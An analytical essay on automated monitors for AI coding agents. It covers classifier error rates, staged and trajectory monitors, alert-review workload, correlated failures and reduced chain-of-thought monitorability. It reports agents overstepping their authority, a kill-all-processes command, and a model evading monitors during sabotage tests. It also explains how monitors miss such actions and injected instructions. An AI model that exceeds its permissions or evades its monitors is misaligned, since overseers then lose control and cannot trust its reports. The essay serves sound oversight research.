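Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve nearly every request it makes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, an AI model that now makes many of these decisions by allowing or blocking actions. Actions that only read files go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse. The classifier checks most other actions.

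A fast first filter answers only yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second check reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence the decision. Anthropic published these error rates:

| What Anthropic tested | First filter alone | Both stages |
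|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, in 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its authority | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier missed about nine of the 52 real cases, or 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully.

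Few people seem to check that carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each received one request for a clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is so large that more careful testers would probably have narrowed it but not closed it.

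Clearly dangerous commands are also the easy cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority, or 81 per cent, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The account is second-hand, and another Claude model did the grading, with human checks. Some of the missed actions never went to the classifier. Among the kinds of action that do, the miss rate was about 70 per cent. If these figures are right, a published error rate is a poor guide to how the monitor will perform on a different mix of work, and an employer would need to test the monitor on the tasks her own agents do.

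Outside testing can also improve a monitor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The second test included attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

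Anthropic also commissioned a test with malicious instructions hidden in material that agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But they succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of what the monitor added. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Its automatic reviewer cut the success rate from 19 to 6 per cent, though the attacks that still succeeded would have done irreversible harm outside the test.

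### Checking a whole sequence of actions

An agent might move a company's customer records to a temporary folder, then delete all temporary files three hours later to free up space. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they destroy the records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for problems of this kind. The company introduced it after a model built for long tasks repeatedly overstepped its limits in internal use. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

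OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity, but it gave no error rates. In one of these low-severity cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it did anything, so the rating describes the outcome fairly well, but not what the command could have done.

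A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger system with several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

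For the most serious alarms, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible because it makes staff pause the activity when they are unsure. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so an hour can pass before the activity is paused. This may limit harm that builds up over hours, but an action that takes seconds needs an automatic block.

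### A million actions a day

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce more alarms than people can review. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are genuine is then:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{90}{10{,}089} \approx 0.9\%$$

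If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs 841 hours of work a day, or about 105 people working eight hours each. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The table compares this monitor with one that has the error rates Anthropic measured on real actions.

| Monitor | False alarms per day | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Hours of review |
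|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, 10% missed | 9,999 | 90 | 10 | 841 |
| Anthropic's first filter (8.5%, 6.6%) | 84,992 | 93 | 7 | 7,090 |
| Anthropic's two stages (0.4%, 17%) | 4,000 | 83 | 17 | 340 |

In practice, Claude Code sends most blocked actions back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. A person takes over the approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, so a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. This removes nearly all of the 340 hours. But it also means people may never look at most of the 83 genuine alarms, from which they could have learned what their agents tend to get wrong.

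Another way to reduce the work is to alert people only about irreversible actions. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions are irreversible and all 100 harmful ones are among them. The first monitor in the table would then raise 99 false alarms and 90 genuine ones. Two people could review all 189 in a day, and nearly half would be real problems.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A second monitor helps most if it catches what the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions independently, together they miss only 1 per cent. But if the second misses eight out of ten harmful actions that got past the first, together they miss 8 per cent, and the company gains little by paying for the second monitor.

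The Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation computers with identical software on its first flight in 1996. A number grew too large for the space the programmers had reserved for it, and both computers shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The backup could have taken over if a circuit had broken, but it had the same programming mistake as the main computer.

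Having different people write the programs doesn't fully solve this. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of one program, each written separately to the same specification. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. The programmers evidently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

AI models also make similar mistakes, perhaps because developers train them on similar data. In a 2025 study, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used quiz questions rather than dangerous commands, but it gives a reason to doubt that a monitor from the same developer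 as the agent offers independent judgement. Anthropic's classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the company described it, is such a monitor.

### How much testing is enough?

Engineers can work out from physics when a falling jet has to pull up. No such calculation exists for an AI monitor, so developers estimate its reliability by testing it on examples. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of harmful actions, they need to see it catch about 300 representative harmful actions without a miss. Anthropic had 52 real ones, because its staff could collect them only when an agent had tried something it shouldn't.

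Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation classes a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate such reliability for an AI monitor by collecting examples.

The AI monitor also loses the main advantage of runtime assurance, which is that the monitor can stay simple while the controller becomes more complex. Judging whether a change to a hospital's software is harmful requires understanding the software. As agents take on more difficult work, their monitors have to become more capable, which makes the monitors harder to verify.

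### When the reasoning reveals less

Some monitors look for harmful plans in a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. According to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which this reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A more detailed OpenAI document, quoted by The Stack, describes the change as a "substantial decrease". Astra could better control what it wrote in its chain of thought, and in some tests it carried out sabotage tasks without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking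 text.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags are hard to interpret when monitorability also falls. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80. If the next model receives 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times at the same detection rate, or 100 times at half that rate. OpenAI's other tests, in which Astra respected security limits more often, support the explanation that Astra misbehaves less. This evidence is strongest where testers can check what the model did without relying on its reasoning.

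Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same parts of the network several times, so more of the work can happen without appearing in words. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Reid and colleagues note more generally that some methods of oversight depend on properties of current models that may not last.

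### Several kinds of evidence and better audits

A company can make its monitors less dependent on one another by giving them different evidence. Anthropic's classifier does not use the agent's reasoning, so it can block a harmful command whatever the agent has written about it. A monitor that reads the reasoning may catch a harmful plan whose individual commands look harmless. OpenAI's staged system adds the model's internal activity as evidence. All three may still fail together if they rely on the same mistaken definition of harm, so it also helps to have different people define and test the limits.

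Combining monitors reduces some errors but increases others. Two independent monitors that each raise false alarms for 1 per cent of harmless actions will together block nearly 2 per cent of them if either can block an action. If both must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions will together miss 19 per cent.

People can also audit a sample of what the monitors let through. In the example with a million actions a day, Anthropic's two stages would miss 17 harmful ones. An auditor who checked 1,000 of the allowed actions at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding any. If all 17 were among the 10,000 irreversible actions and she picked her 1,000 from those, her chance would be about 83 per cent. Audits therefore work much better when people know where serious harm is likely. People can also plant known dangerous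 actions, as Apollo Research did, to find out what the monitors miss elsewhere.

### What is left for people to do

When a monitor makes the immediate decisions, people still decide how cautious it should be. In the example, Anthropic's two stages together would let through about ten more harmful actions than the first filter alone, but would spare users about 81,000 false alarms. Using the first filter alone would therefore mean nearly 8,000 extra interruptions for each additional harmful action prevented. That would be absurd if the harm were an overwritten draft, but might be worthwhile if it were the loss of a hospital's records. People can make this choice without time pressure, and it requires judging how serious the harm is, which error rates don't measure.

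People also handle the cases that a monitor passes on to them. Like Bainbridge's operators, they then have to take over a process they haven't been following. A staff member paged about an agent that has worked for nine hours has half an hour to understand what it did. A good record of its actions will help, as will the rule that the agent stops if she is still unsure.

Auto GCAS meets the requirements of supervision well for one narrow danger. It detects the danger and acts within the intervention window, people decided in advance what it should do, and the pilot can override it. An AI monitor can also meet these requirements when the harm from its misses is small or reversible, provided that someone measures those misses and has the authority to change or stop the system. Where a single miss could cause serious, permanent harm, a miss rate of 7 or 17 per cent is far too high for the monitor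 to be the only check.

The courts may have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state claims the company developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may do this better if the monitor handles the routine requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. Plans may need changing more often, but the difference is also consistent with people paying more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.
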